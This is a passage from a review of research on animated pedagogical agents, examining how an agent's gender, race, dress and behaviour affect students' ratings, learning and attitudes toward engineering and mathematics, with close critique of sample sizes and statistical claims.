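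The results for public speaking are mixed. Aymerich-Franch and Bailenson (2014) had some students watch their double give a successful speech and others imagine themselves giving one. Men were less anxious than women after watching the double, and women were less anxious than men after imagining the speech. Nobody watched a stranger, so the experiment does not test resemblance. An earlier study by Kleinlogel's group included a stranger and found that a double helped men with low self-efficacy the most. But it had only 76 students, about 28 of them women, which is too few to establish much about differences between subgroups.

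### What the null results leave possible

The experiments by Ozogul and by Zhao each make it unlikely that gender matching has an average benefit above about 0.4 standard deviations, at least in a short lesson on a screen. This is a reason to doubt that Makransky's larger effects came from gender matching, although learners may respond differently in virtual reality. A benefit that large was never likely, since it would rival the effect of adding an agent in the first place. Both experiments could easily have missed a benefit of 0.1 or less, which would be more in line with research on how matching students with human teachers affects test scores.

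A benefit for girls alone could also be larger than the average. In Ozogul's first experiment, girls scored 0.19 standard deviations higher with the girl agent, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.19 to 0.57. The estimates for race are even less precise. Even comparing all 28 white students who had an Asian or Black agent with the 14 who had a white one gives a margin of error of more than 0.6 standard deviations.

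These experiments also gave students little opportunity to study more. Zhao's students could not stop or rewind the video, and the two groups in Ozogul's experiment spent about the same time on the program. If students like a matching agent more, the most likely benefit is that they use the program more often or give up less quickly. A fixed-length lesson prevents this, so it can show only whether students learn more per minute.

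A study in the National Science Foundation's public archive used records from self-paced online courses in a large urban school district, where students had more control over their effort and remote instructors taught closely scripted lessons. Black students were more engaged in lessons with a same-race instructor, even though they saw little of the instructor and the teaching was impersonal, but their achievement was no different. The finding suggests that a teacher's race can affect engagement even when the teacher has almost no control over the lesson. However, the instructors were real people, so an animated agent might not have the same effect.

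Nobody yet knows whether the effects of a matching agent would grow or fade with time. Having a Black teacher affected Black students' college enrolment many years later, and a test taken minutes after a lesson could not detect a similarly delayed effect of an agent. But students may stop noticing an agent's face after a few weeks. In the German English-tutoring trial, which did not test matching, an early benefit later became a loss.

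A company whose tutoring program has several thousand regular users could test the effect of gender matching by assigning agents at random for a school year. It would need about 3,100 students, evenly divided by gender, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average effect of 0.1 standard deviations. Besides test scores, it could record how long students choose to study and which courses they take the following year.

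## How an agent's gender, race and demeanour change what students think of it

Students may judge two agents differently even when both read the same script. Social role theory predicts that women and men alike will find a male-looking agent more expert, which would be a main effect of the agent rather than a matching effect. In the 2000s, several experiments found that students considered male agents more knowledgeable, and a few found that students learned more from them. Later results are less consistent, and an agent's age, clothes and manner can matter as much as its gender.

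### Male agents as experts

In *Pedagogical Agent Design*, Baylor and Kim (2004) report two experiments in which an agent helped students plan a course of instruction. The first had 312 students and eight agents, which differed in gender, race (Black or white) and drawing style but gave identical messages in a computer-generated voice. The second had 229 students and twelve agents, each acting as an expert, a motivator or a mentor. In both experiments, students rated the male agents as more knowledgeable and intelligent than the female agents. According to Armando and colleagues, the students learned equally well from both.

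Students' self-efficacy rose more with male agents in the first experiment and more with female agents in the second. Baylor and Kim link higher self-efficacy to agents that seem less intelligent, perhaps because students feel more capable beside them. Female agents seemed less intelligent in both experiments, so this link fits only the second experiment's results.

Other experiments did find a difference in learning. In Moreno and colleagues (2002), 39 students watched an agent explain blood pressure and then took a multiple-choice test. Students with a male agent scored higher, perhaps, the researchers suggested, because the female agents did not fit a stereotype of teachers as men. But students also saw the female agents as very feminine, so they may have objected to that particular look rather than to a woman teaching. With about 20 students in each group, only a difference of roughly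 0.65 standard deviations or more would have been statistically significant, and gender alone is unlikely to have an effect that large.

Two later experiments used agents presented as fellow learners. In *The Impact of Effective Expression and Gender of a Learning Companion*, Kim and Baylor (2005) found that 142 undergraduates recalled more with a male companion. In *Pedagogical Agents as Learning Companions*, Kim, Baylor and Shen (2007) found an effect on recall among 56 trainee teachers, who also rated the male companion as more engaging, more human-like and better at helping them learn. Arroyo and colleagues (2009) also found that female students learned more mathematics with a male companion.

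| Experiment | Students | Agents with higher ratings | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moreno and colleagues (2002) | 39 | – | Better with male agents |
| Baylor and Kim (2004), first | 312 | Male | No difference |
| Baylor and Kim (2004), second | 229 | Male | No difference |
| Kim and Baylor (2005) | 142 | Male, if cheerful | Better recall with male agent |
| Kim and colleagues (2007) | 56 | Male | Better recall with male agent |
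| Zhao and colleagues (2025) | 196 | Female | No difference |

The three largest experiments found no difference in learning between male and female agents, so the advantage for male agents in the smaller experiments is doubtful. The higher ratings for male agents in the 2000s are better established, because they appeared in both large and small experiments.

### Higher ratings for female agents

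The last row of the table covers the 196 students whom Zhao and colleagues assigned to an agent rather than to the filmed lecturer. On average, these students rated female agents higher than male agents for credibility (5.39 against 5.05) and for how well the agent helped them learn (4.42 against 4.02). They also felt more positive emotion with female agents (2.36 against 2.08 out of 5). Each of these differences is about a third of a standard deviation. Female agents also scored slightly higher for being engaging and human-like, but those differences could be due to chance.

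Zhao and colleagues use social role theory to interpret the results. A stereotype of women as nurturing could explain the positive emotion but not the credibility ratings, because stereotypes associate competence and authority with men.

Perhaps stereotypes have changed since 2004. Armando and colleagues cite research by Eagly showing that people now see less difference in competence between women and men, though they still see women as warmer. They also describe a study by Nag and Yalçın in which 72 people rated pictures of male and female agents about equally for competence. However, Zhao and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Khokhlova and colleagues in which male virtual instructors got higher ratings, even for enthusiasm and expressiveness. A general change in attitudes would not produce opposite results two years apart.

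The participants' gender is a less likely explanation. The proportion of women was similar in all three studies, at about two-thirds of Zhao's students, 27 of Moreno's 39 and 218 of the 312 in Baylor and Kim's first experiment. Zhao's male and female students also did not differ significantly in how they rated male and female agents.

The agents' design seems the most likely reason. Zhao's male agents used the original female lecturer's movements and a converted version of her voice. Armando and colleagues summarise experiments by McDonnell and colleagues in which a male figure with a woman's walk looked ambiguous in gender. A lecturer's gestures reveal less about gender than a walk does, but combined with the converted voice, they could have made the male agents slightly unconvincing.

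The older experiments may have had the reverse problem. In Baylor and Kim's 2003 experiment, students judged male agents more extraverted and more agreeable than female ones. A stereotype of men as experts does not predict that they will seem more agreeable, so those male agents may have been more appealing characters. To separate the effect of gender from differences between individual characters, researchers could record several men and several women giving the same lesson and build one agent from each recording.

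### Age, dress and fit with the subject

Agents that differ in gender often differ in other ways too. Shiban, Schelhorn and colleagues (2015), in *The appearance effect*, studied university students who prepared for an exam with online cases. Female students were more motivated and interested with a female agent but performed better with a male one. But the male agent was also older and wore a tie, while the female agent was young and pretty. The researchers suggest that students saw the man as the expert and the woman as someone like themselves. Age and dress alone could explain both results. Also testing an older woman in a suit and a young man in casual clothes would have shown which of these features mattered.

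Clothes can also affect how well an agent fits its subject. In *Contextually relevant pedagogical agents*, Veletsianos (2010) had an agent that looked like either a scientist or an artist teach students about nanotechnology or punk rock. He found that students stereotyped the agents and that this influenced their learning, though some said they resisted the stereotype. A designer can therefore change an agent's apparent expertise without changing its gender or race.

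People may also judge whether an agent's gender fits its subject. Armando and colleagues describe a quiz game by Lee in which players could change their answers after hearing an agent's advice. Players were more likely to follow a male agent on sport and a female agent on fashion. The female agent looked particularly feminine, so a female agent in sports clothes might have been more persuasive about sport.

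Some of the difference remains even when researchers remove most visual cues. In another experiment in the review, 32 people introduced themselves to an interviewer whose face was blurred. The male and female interviewers wore the same clothes and behaved the same way. Participants still rated the woman as warmer, but did not rate the man as more dominant. This fits Eagly's finding that the warmth stereotype has lasted better than the competence stereotype.

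First impressions may also weaken once an agent starts to respond. In a study by Kulms and colleagues, 14 people who saw only still pictures of the agents applied gender stereotypes to them. In the main experiment, 72 people talked with the same agents and did not attribute more masculine traits to the male agents or more feminine traits to the female agents. If this is typical, studies that ask students to rate pictures will overestimate how much an agent's gender matters in a real lesson.

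### Black experts and Black tutors

In Baylor and Kim's second experiment, students did better on transfer when the expert agent was Black than when it was white. This was a benefit for students as a whole, not an effect of matching the agent's race to the student's.

Baylor and Kim describe the Black expert as a non-traditional representation and discuss their results in terms of Bandura's social cognitive theory, which holds that people must pay attention to a model before they can learn from it. An expert who does not fit students' expectations might hold their attention for longer. If so, the benefit should shrink as Black experts become more familiar, so it would be a poor basis for a permanent design.

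There are reasons to doubt this explanation. By Moreno and colleagues' logic, a female expert was also non-traditional, yet female agents did not improve learning in either of Baylor and Kim's experiments. The finding is also statistically fragile. If the researchers divided the 229 students evenly, about 38 had a Black expert and 38 a white one. A simple comparison of two groups that size reaches significance only when the difference is at least about 0.45 standard deviations, more than most estimates of the benefit of having an agent at all. Two decades later, Zhao's experiment found no learning advantage for Black agents and no overall effect of the agent's race on ratings.

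A much larger experiment found harm for some learners. Bartoš, Glogowsky and Rincke (2025), in *The Color of Knowledge*, recruited more than 2,400 American adults to watch video tutorials on a sliding-tile puzzle and then solve puzzles for money. The researchers hired Hispanic actors as tutors, and a film visual-effects artist changed the actors' skin to look Black or white, so the teaching was the same in both versions. Because each puzzle strategy involves a particular sequence of moves, the researchers could also tell whether people had used what the tutor taught.

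Conservatives solved 18.8 per cent fewer puzzles after watching a Black tutor. The share who learned and used the tutor's strategy was 8.4 percentage points lower, which implies a fall from about 63 to 54 per cent. Liberals did equally well with both tutors.

The conservatives did not expect to do worse with a Black tutor and did not avoid Black tutors when they could choose, so a survey of preferences would not have detected the bias. Bartoš and colleagues conclude that it was unconscious.

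The gap disappeared when the researchers paid five times as much for each puzzle. They argue that higher stakes make people think more deliberately. Most work with tutoring software is everyday practice in which no single exercise matters much, so it may be closer to the lower-paid version, where the bias appeared. However, the tutors in the study were real people, and the learners were adults who saw them only briefly.

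If most of Baylor and Kim's students were liberal, these results could explain why the study found no harm from Black experts, but not why Black experts helped, because liberals in the puzzle experiment learned no more from Black tutors than from white ones. Until someone repeats the original experiment with more students, designers should not count on a Black expert to improve test scores, though the liberals' results suggest that a Black agent need not lower them.

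### Responsiveness and dominance

Agents of the same gender can behave very differently, and researchers have tested two kinds of behaviour in some detail, rapport and dominance. An agent shows rapport by nodding, smiling and shifting posture in response to the learner, and it can show dominance through its posture.

Karacora, Dehghani and colleagues (2012), in *The Influence of Virtual Agents’ Gender and Rapport on Enhancing Math Performance*, gave 74 adults two sets of 24 mathematics problems, with ten minutes for each set. Participants did the first set alone. During the second, an agent on another screen told them what to do and how much time was left. A camera and microphone tracked participants while the agent gave spoken instructions and asked questions, so that responsive agents could nod or smile at suitable moments. Unresponsive agents only blinked, breathed and made other minimal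 movements.

The table shows how many more problems participants solved correctly in the second set than in the first. The two figures for agents of the participant's own gender are inferred from the published averages.

| Agent's gender | Responsive agent | Unresponsive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite to participant's | 2.56 | 0.87 |
| Same as participant's | about 1.7 | about 1.4 |

Responsiveness helped on average. Karacora and colleagues conclude that it helped only when the agent was of the opposite gender, because only that effect was statistically significant. But they did not report whether the effects for opposite-gender and same-gender agents, about 1.7 and 0.3 problems, differed significantly. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.11 for that comparison, so the first experiment is weak evidence that gender mattered.

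*Closing the gender gap in STEM with friendly male instructors?* (Krämer, Karacora and colleagues, 2016) provides stronger evidence, from 128 adults. Performance and effort improved significantly when participants worked with a responsive agent of the opposite gender. All four people who wrote the first paper also wrote this one, and the two designs are nearly the same, so the larger sample may include the smaller one.

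The researchers also reported different predictions in the two papers. In 2012 they wrote that they expected an agent of the opposite gender to help, but in 2016 they wrote that they had expected women to benefit from a female agent and that the results went against this. A new experiment with a preregistered prediction would be more convincing than either paper.

One explanation is social facilitation, in which people perform differently because someone else is present. Participants may have tried harder to impress a lifelike character of the opposite sex. Karacora and colleagues support this with an experiment by Hayes and colleagues in which men did better at mathematics in front of a female agent. But according to Armando and colleagues, that happened only when the men saw their own avatar from behind. When they saw the virtual room through the avatar's eyes, they did worse with the female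 agent than with a male agent or no agent.

Another explanation applies only to women. Park, Kondrak and colleagues (2018) argue in *Positive Feedback From Male Authority Figures Boosts Women’s Math Outcomes* that women in mathematics look for signs of whether the men in charge will judge them by their gender. A man who nods and smiles may reassure them. This cannot be the whole explanation, because men in Krämer's experiment also did better with a responsive agent of the opposite gender.

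In both experiments, the agent watched people solve problems but did not teach them any mathematics, so the results concern effort and concentration. A student might not learn more from a lesson with the same agent. Participants did not report more rapport with the responsive agents, so their opinions, like those about the puzzle tutors, did not reliably show how the agent affected them.

Researchers have studied dominance mainly in male agents. In *Stereotype Threat in Virtual Learning Environments* (2019), Chang and colleagues tested whether a male instructor's sexist body language would harm women's performance in mathematics. Seventy-six women learned to solve arithmetic problems from a male agent with either a dominant or a non-dominant posture, and later solved problems without the agent present. Women taught by the dominant agent remembered less and performed worse. Each woman also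 controlled a male or female avatar in the virtual classroom, but the avatar's gender made no significant difference.

The idea that dominance can signal sexism comes partly from research on people. Logel, Walton and colleagues found that male engineering students who scored highly on a subtle measure of sexism behaved more dominantly towards a woman they believed was a classmate, and showed more sexual interest in her. The researchers argue that this behaviour can make women feel judged as women and so undermine their performance.

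Chang's experiment cannot show that stereotype threat was responsible, because it had no male learners and no female instructor. A domineering teacher may be unpleasant and distracting for everyone. This simpler explanation is more plausible now that the large replications have found almost no effect of stereotype threat on women's mathematics scores. Either way, the experiment is a reason not to give an agent a dominant posture in the hope of making it look more expert.

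### The same behaviour from a man and a woman

People sometimes judge the same behaviour differently depending on the agent's gender. In an experiment by Ait Challal and Grynszpan, 24 people watched agents that looked at them for different amounts of time. When the agents stared directly at them for long periods, people found the female agent less agreeable than the male one. The researchers suggest that people tolerate dominance less from women than from men.

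Male agents may also get more credit for being friendly. Kim and Baylor found that students viewed the male companion more favourably than the female one when both expressed positive emotion. The difference was minimal when their expressions were neutral or negative. This may be because people expect women to be cheerful and notice cheerfulness more in men.

Older research on human teachers found a different pattern. Zhao and colleagues describe a 1988 study by Kierstead and colleagues in which smiling and socialising with students improved women's ratings but made little difference to men's. In both findings, the effect of warmth depends on gender, but the gender that benefits more is different.

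People also don't always think less of a female agent for being critical. In an experiment by Feng and colleagues, 63 people acted out a scene and received negative feedback from an agent. The participants found the female agent more helpful and more inspiring than the male one, but they blamed themselves more after her criticism. The evidence that people penalise assertive female agents is therefore suggestive at best.

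### Sexual and abusive talk

Some of the clearest differences are in how users speak to agents. Armando and colleagues summarise a study in which De Angeli and Brahnam compared conversations with a male and a female chatbot. Users sent the female chatbot several violent sexual propositions and threatened it with rape. They sent the male chatbot only a few propositions, none of them violent, and their other sexual comments to it were about its girlfriend.

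A later study by Brahnam and De Angeli had 200 participants and 19 text chatbots with cartoon faces. Most came in male and female pairs, including Black, white, older and child characters. Participants directed more sexual talk, swearing and comments about appearance at the female chatbots, even in the child pair. They talked more about jobs, money and achievements with the older characters in formal clothes, and did so more with the older man than the older woman.

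These chatbots were not tutors, and students may behave better when a teacher can read the conversation. But a school that introduces a female agent should decide beforehand how the agent will respond to sexual remarks. If the agent jokes along or changes the subject, pupils could learn that such remarks are acceptable. Replacing it with a male agent would probably reduce the abuse, but it would also remove a female figure from a teaching role because of how some users treat women.

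### Ratings that reward a stereotype

A designer might raise ratings by making female agents warm and male agents authoritative, but this would present thousands of students with the stereotype that women encourage and men explain. Armando and colleagues describe a related conflict between learning and inclusion. They think the evidence favours male agents for learning, but they recommend female agents for including girls and women. They add that the research is not strong enough to show that male agents are better in every field.

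The conflict over learning is probably smaller than they suggest. The largest experiments found no difference in learning between male and female agents, so choosing a female mathematics tutor is unlikely to reduce learning much. The conflict over ratings is real, because ratings can affect which product a school buys and whether students keep using it.

It is harder to say how much damage a stereotyped agent does. Armando and colleagues cite an experiment by Dill and colleagues in which men who had seen highly stereotyped female video-game characters were more tolerant of a real case of sexual harassment than a comparison group who had seen pictures of politicians in suits. The politicians differed from the game characters in far more than gender stereotypes. A friendly female tutor is also much less extreme than a sexualised game character, so the experiment is weak evidence of how students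 would respond to her.

A company could reinforce stereotypes without intending to. Suppose it tests stern and friendly versions of a male and a female tutor, and keeps every version that students rate above 4 out of 5. If both friendly versions pass, but the stern man scores 4.1 and the stern woman 3.9, the company will drop only the stern woman. After many such tests, its catalogue could include both stern and friendly men but only friendly women.

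The company could avoid this by testing each manner with all its agents and judging it by what students learn. The experiments on rapport and dominance suggest starting with agents that are all responsive and never domineering. Some students might still rate the female agents as warmer and the male agents as more expert, but the agents' behaviour would give them no reason to.

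## Agents as role models in science and engineering

Some researchers have used educational agents to change what students think of a subject rather than to teach it. In most of these studies, at least one agent is a young woman who promotes engineering. She is a counter-stereotypical agent, meaning one from a group that stereotypes exclude from the agent's role. Girls and women often viewed engineering more favorably right after listening to her. But the experiments were small, and there seems to be no study of whether the students later took more engineering courses.

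### Young, female and "cool"

Baylor, Rosenberg-Kima and Plant (2006), in *Interface Agents as Social Models*, varied the age, gender and "coolness" of an agent meant to improve undergraduate women's attitudes towards engineering. Women who met a female agent reported more positive stereotypes of engineers, while those who met a male agent found engineering more useful and engaging, so neither was better on all of these measures.

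*Interface Agents as Social Models for Female Students* (Rosenberg-Kima, Baylor and colleagues, 2008) describes two further experiments. In the first, women who could see the agent were more interested in engineering, thought it more useful and had higher self-efficacy than women who only heard a voice. The second compared eight agents, one for each combination of young or old, male or female, and "cool" or not. *Animated Engineering Tutors*, by Ozogul, Johnson and Reisslein, reports that the two young, "cool" agents, a man and a woman, produced more interest and self-efficacy than the other six. The agent's gender clearly mattered only for stereotypes, with women stereotyping engineering less after meeting a female agent.

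These results fit Bandura's idea that people learn from models they identify with, and suggest that a young woman may identify with a man of her own age and style. But the evidence is weak. Armando and colleagues count 111 participants, so at most about 14 women met each agent. Three features and four outcomes also allow 28 statistical tests, one or two of which would probably be significant by chance. The 2006 paper has three of the same authors and varied the same three features, so it may describe some of the same women.

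A third paper, *The influence of computer-based model's race and gender on female students' attitudes* (Rosenberg-Kima, Plant and colleagues, 2010), also examined race. In the study, 80 Black women and 39 white women listened to a Black or white agent who was either male or female. Agents that matched the women in both race and gender tended to work best. Black women were most interested in engineering after listening to the Black female agent, and they stereotyped the field less after listening to a Black agent of either gender. White women responded better to female agents than to male ones, whatever the agent's race.

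One result does not fit the similarity-attraction hypothesis. The white male agent influenced Black women significantly more than the white female agent did, even though she shared their gender. Perhaps encouragement from the group that dominates engineering means more, as Park and colleagues argue about male authority figures in mathematics. Or the white female agent may have been a less appealing character. With about 20 Black women per agent, a simple comparison of two agents is significant only if they differ by at least 0.6 standard deviations, so the exact ranking of the four agents could easily change in a larger study.

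### Middle-school pupils

In *Changing Middle-School Students' Attitudes and Performance Regarding Engineering with Computer-based Social Models*, Plant, Baylor and colleagues (2009) tested 61 girls and 45 boys, aged about 13 or 14. Pupils met a female agent, a male agent or no agent, and later took a mathematics test. Those who met the female agent were more interested in engineering, thought it more useful and did better on the test. Boys benefited as well as girls.

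A female engineer agent both matches girls' gender and counters a stereotype, so the girls' results cannot show which of the two matters. Because she does not match boys' gender, their improvement is some of the best evidence that a counter-stereotypical agent can help students who do not resemble her.

According to Armando and colleagues, girls who met the male agent stereotyped engineering more than girls who met the female agent or no agent. A male agent who promotes engineering to girls may remind them how many engineers are men. Boys stereotyped engineering less after meeting either agent than after meeting none.

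The gain in mathematics scores is surprising because the agent talked about engineering careers and taught no mathematics. Plant and colleagues attribute the gain to self-efficacy, based on a mediation analysis, which tests whether an effect shrinks after controlling for a third measure. This analysis provides weaker evidence than the experiment itself because the researchers did not randomly assign pupils' levels of self-efficacy. Both agents also raised self-efficacy, but pupils scored higher with the female agent than with the male one, so self-efficacy is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

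With about 35 pupils in each group, a simple comparison would be statistically significant only if the groups differed by nearly half a standard deviation or more. Agents that teach usually have a smaller effect than that, so a short talk about careers probably does not raise mathematics scores that much. The study needs to be repeated with more pupils.

The table shows where female and male agents differed in these experiments, with some details from the summary by Armando and colleagues.

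| Experiment | Students | Better with female agents | Better with male agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baylor and colleagues, 2006 | Undergraduate women | Stereotypes | Usefulness, engagement |
| Rosenberg-Kima and colleagues, 2008 | 111 women | Stereotypes | – |
| Rosenberg-Kima and colleagues, 2010 | 80 Black women, when the agent was Black | Interest, self-efficacy, usefulness, liking | – |
| Same paper | 80 Black women, when the agent was white | – | Self-efficacy, usefulness, liking |
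| Same paper | 39 white women | Interest, stereotypes | – |
| Plant and colleagues, 2009 | 106 pupils | Interest, usefulness, mathematics scores, girls' stereotypes | – |

### The story the agent tells

In the 2008, 2009 and 2010 studies, the agent described four female engineers and the benefits of engineering, so students heard about successful women even when the agent was male. This partly answers the objection that a drawn face has no life history, because the histories were those of the engineers and the agent only narrated them. It also means that the experiments do not show how a female agent would affect girls if she taught physics without mentioning any engineers.

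The story could also explain some of the difference between pupils who had an agent and pupils who didn't. Plant and colleagues say their comparison group did not interact with an agent, while Armando and colleagues say this group heard the same story from a voice alone. If the comparison group heard nothing, the story may have raised the other pupils' interest regardless of who told it. The comparison between the female and male agents is more reliable because both told the story.

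Researchers could separate the effect of the narrator's gender from that of the engineers' gender by varying the two independently. Half of the students would hear about four female engineers and half about four male ones, and within each half, some would have a female narrator and others a male one. If the women in the story account for most of the effect, a company could get most of the benefit by rewriting the script.

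### How feminine a presenter of computing may look

A female agent can go against one stereotype and still lose credibility because of another. In *Visual Gender and Its Motivational and Cognitive Effects* (Gulz, Haake and Tärning, 2007), 158 Swedish students aged 17 to 19 watched a two-minute talk about a university programme in computer engineering. One of four animated presenters gave the talk: a more feminine woman, a less feminine woman, a more masculine man or a less masculine man. All four used the same slides, script and head movements, and both the female and male voices came from one recording of a woman.

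The more feminine woman had a softer face, larger eyes, fuller red lips, longer lashes and coloured hair. After the talk, students saw pictures of all four presenters and ranked them. If looks made no difference, each presenter would get about 40 first places and 40 last places.

| Presenter | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|
| More feminine woman | 40 | 52 |
| Less feminine woman | 48 | 25 |
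| Less masculine man | 47 | 24 |
| More masculine man | 23 | 57 |

Students put the more feminine woman first as often as expected by chance, and the more masculine man did worse. But they objected to the two for different reasons. Many found the man dull, while ten students, five of them women, argued against the more feminine presenter because she was a woman or because she was that kind of woman. One wrote that she "did not seem to belong there". Nobody made this argument against the less feminine woman, and ten students wanted her as presenter because she was a woman.

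Some students who wanted to see a woman in the role still ranked the more feminine woman last. Six complained that she wore too much make-up, although she had only lipstick and longer, darker lashes. The study suggests that lipstick and styled hair can lead some students to doubt that a woman belongs in computing. It does not show how feminine an agent can look before this happens, because it used only one drawing of each kind and students mentioned gender in just 35 of their 316 explanations.

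The presenters that students preferred were not always the ones that influenced them most. Gulz and colleagues also asked students how the talk had changed their attitude to the programme. They report that men's attitudes improved most when they heard the more masculine man or the more feminine woman, the two presenters that men most often ranked last. Women's attitudes improved least when they heard the less masculine man, whom women most often ranked first, and about equally with the other three.

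However, these attitude scores contain an error. Gulz and colleagues left out students whose attitude had changed only "a little". The remaining 68 students could each score at most three points in either direction, so the published positive and negative scores should total no more than 204, but they total 367. Until someone corrects the figures, the contrast between preference and influence is only tentative.

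Cherchiglia (2019), in *The Creation of STEM Role Models*, gave middle-school pupils virtual mentors on a website of science games. Some mentors looked like scientists or other technical workers, and some did not. In interviews, both boys and girls were more inclined to choose the mentors who looked like technical workers, and considered them better role models. But on questionnaires about interest and self-efficacy, boys seemed to benefit more from those mentors, while girls seemed to do better with the others.

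A possible reason is that a typical scientist's look reminds some girls of the kind of person they don't want to become. Gulz and colleagues describe research by Rommes and colleagues in which Dutch teenagers pictured a computer scientist as an unsociable, badly dressed man who was "married to his computer". A woman in ordinary clothes who is good at science may be easier to identify with. However, Cherchiglia calls the study exploratory, and other evidence conflicts with it. Isvik and Catete (2025), in *Investigating Avatar Representation in Computing-Infused Curricula*, cite a study of a science game in which women enjoyed playing most, and felt most immersed, when the role-model figures were scientists rather than athletes or geometric shapes.

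### Girls who treat an agent as a companion

The way an agent treats students may also change how they feel about mathematics. In *Gendered Socialization with an Embodied Agent*, Kim and Lim studied 120 ninth-graders, about half Latino and half white, who were taking introductory algebra at two American high schools. The students spent two lessons with Chris, an agent who looked and sounded like a teenager. Chris explained each idea, spoke of "our problem", praised good work and told students that mathematics would give them more opportunities later.

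Latina girls gave Chris an average of 5.1 out of 7, Latino boys 4.5, white girls 4.1 and white boys 3.2. Girls' self-efficacy in mathematics rose over the two days and boys' did not. All four groups improved on the algebra test, with no significant difference between them, but the researchers had complete results for only 69 of the 120 pupils.

The experiment had no group without an agent. The increase in self-efficacy was measured from before the lessons to after them, although Armando and colleagues list the experiment as comparing girls with and without an agent. Two days of practice with instant feedback might have produced the same increase without Chris.

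Interviews with eight white boys, eight white girls and six Latina girls help explain why the ratings differed. The girls called Chris by name, said "he" or "she", and noticed the agent's hair and tone of voice. One boy saw Chris as "a little computer thing", and about half of the boys skipped or ignored explanations they found unhelpful. Because they treated Chris as a person, some girls felt hurt when the agent told them they were wrong.

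The girls also compared Chris with their teachers. Most said their teacher did not care whether they learned, and the Latina girls were the unhappiest. One described her teacher as "kind of intimidating" and Chris as "upbeat and friendly". Pupils who felt least supported in class seem to have gained most from a patient tutor who let them make mistakes in private. Their reasons have more to do with how Chris behaved than how Chris looked.

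Kim and Lim's program randomly assigned each student one of four versions of Chris (Latino or white, male or female) so that a preference for one version would not distort the results. The researchers could have used the data to test matching, but they did not compare the versions. With 30 Latina girls spread over four versions, a comparison of their ratings could have detected only a very large difference. In interviews with six Latina girls, those with a Latino or Latina Chris tended to speak of the agent more affectionately than those with a white Chris, but all six said that their agent had been a great help.

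An earlier study of high-school girls suggests that peer-like agents help some learners more than others. In *Toward Creating Computer-Based Math Learning Favoring High-School Females*, Kim (2009) found that both white and minority girls considered peer-like agents more affable than agents who looked like teachers. Minority girls also performed better with the peer-like agents, but white girls performed better with the teacher-like ones. Kim suggests that minority girls responded to similarity, while white girls applied a stereotype about what an expert looks like. Because this explanation came after the results, a new study would have to test it by predicting the pattern in advance.

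English learners, like the Latina girls in the algebra study, seem to value an agent more than their classmates do. *Intelligent Tutoring Systems, Pedagogical Agent Design, and Hispanic English Language Learners* (Allessio, 2020) reports on 76 middle-school pupils who used MathSpring, a mathematics tutor with an on-screen companion called Jane. Jane looks interested in pupils' work and tells them that effort will make them good at mathematics. English learners found her more useful and helpful than other pupils did. When they designed their own companions, they also made figures that looked more like themselves.

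These pupils may have wanted a role model who resembled them, and Allessio reports that some saw the companion as "like me". But a pupil who struggles to follow a teacher's English also has a practical reason to value extra help, whoever gives it. Letting English learners choose between a companion who resembles them and one who speaks their first language would show which they value more.

### Whether the effects last

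These experiments mostly measured attitudes soon after a short message. Gulz and colleagues asked students about computer engineering right after a two-minute talk, and even Kim and Lim's study lasted only two days. By contrast, some research on human teachers and tutors covered months of contact or followed students into adulthood.

A questionnaire given immediately afterwards can also exaggerate the change, because students who have just heard an agent praise engineering can guess which answers the researchers want. This should not matter much for comparisons of the agents on interest or usefulness, since all the agents in an experiment gave the same message. It matters more for stereotypes, because a female agent talking about female engineers makes it obvious that the study is about women in engineering. Women who met a female agent may have been more careful to avoid sexist answers,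 which could be why the agent's gender affected stereotypes so often.

Later studies have included more kinds of students but have not settled whether the effects last. Johnson (2013) had agents introduce engineering to both younger and older school pupils, and Cherchiglia applied the idea on a games website. None of the studies that Armando and colleagues summarise appears to have followed students long enough to see which courses they chose.

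Testing whether a female agent leads more girls to choose engineering would take many students. If 10 per cent of girls normally choose an engineering course and a female agent would raise this to 12 per cent, an experiment would need about 3,800 girls with each agent for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Schools could supply the enrolment records, so the students would not have to answer questions about engineering and would have less reason to guess what the researchers hoped to find.

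### Learning against inclusion

Armando and colleagues describe a conflict between using male agents for learning and female agents for inclusion. Designers have to choose between the two only if male agents really do teach technical subjects better and a program has room for only one agent.

The largest experiments found no such advantage for male agents, and in the study by Plant and colleagues, pupils did better in mathematics after meeting the female agent. Armando and colleagues also cite a study by Pfeifer and Lugrin in which female students learned a stereotypically male subject better from a female robot. The results favouring female agents are no more reliable than those of the small experiments that favoured male agents. Taken together, the findings give little reason to expect students to learn less from a female physics tutor, although a very small loss or gain remains possible.

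The claim that female agents are the inclusive choice also needs some qualification. A young, "cool" male agent raised women's interest in engineering, and a white female agent helped Black women less than a white male agent did. Some women may not identify with a female agent, and teenage girls may find an older woman in dull clothes less appealing than a young man.

A program can also use more than one agent. One character might explain circuits while another talks about her work as an engineer. Gulz and colleagues suggest using several presenters who take turns, because students disagreed so much about which presenter they liked. Using several characters need not be expensive. Isvik and Catete examined 312 programming activities that teachers and high-school interns had made for other classes. Of the human characters, 53 per cent were women and 45 per cent were people of colour. Neither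 group was significantly more or less likely than other characters to be the expert guide.

If all students had an agent of their own gender, boys would learn mathematics only from men, which Armando and colleagues warn could strengthen the stereotype. Boys in Plant's experiment benefited from meeting a female agent, so matching might have deprived them of some of that benefit. Armando and colleagues also ask what would happen in the long run if boys saw only successful women in these roles. Nobody knows, but a mix of male and female agents avoids the problem.

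A harder conflict is between recruiting girls now and changing stereotypes permanently. Gulz and colleagues argue that attractive young female engineers raise women's self-efficacy partly because women see them as less competent than a typical male engineer. They describe the reaction as "If she is able to do it, I can do it!" If so, an agent could encourage thousands of girls while confirming the prejudice that feminine women are bad at engineering.

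This cannot be the whole explanation, because the young, "cool" man had a similar effect on self-efficacy. Students may find any relaxed person of their own age easier to match than a middle-aged expert. Researchers could test the argument by also asking students how competent each agent seems. The conflict is real if self-efficacy rises only when the agent seems less able.

Armando and colleagues recommend that the agent be a hard-working woman, slightly older than the learners and of similar ethnicity, who builds rapport with them. Some parts have better support than others. The rapport experiment they rely on found that women did better with a responsive man than with a responsive woman.

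The advice about hard work is more promising. Before taking a test, pupils in an experiment by Bagès and colleagues read about a student who was good at mathematics. Girls did better when they read that the student had succeeded through effort, whether the student was a girl or a boy. In a similar experiment, boys benefited as well. An agent who describes how long she struggled with circuits before she understood them may give students confidence without seeming less competent.

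## Voice, accent and dialect

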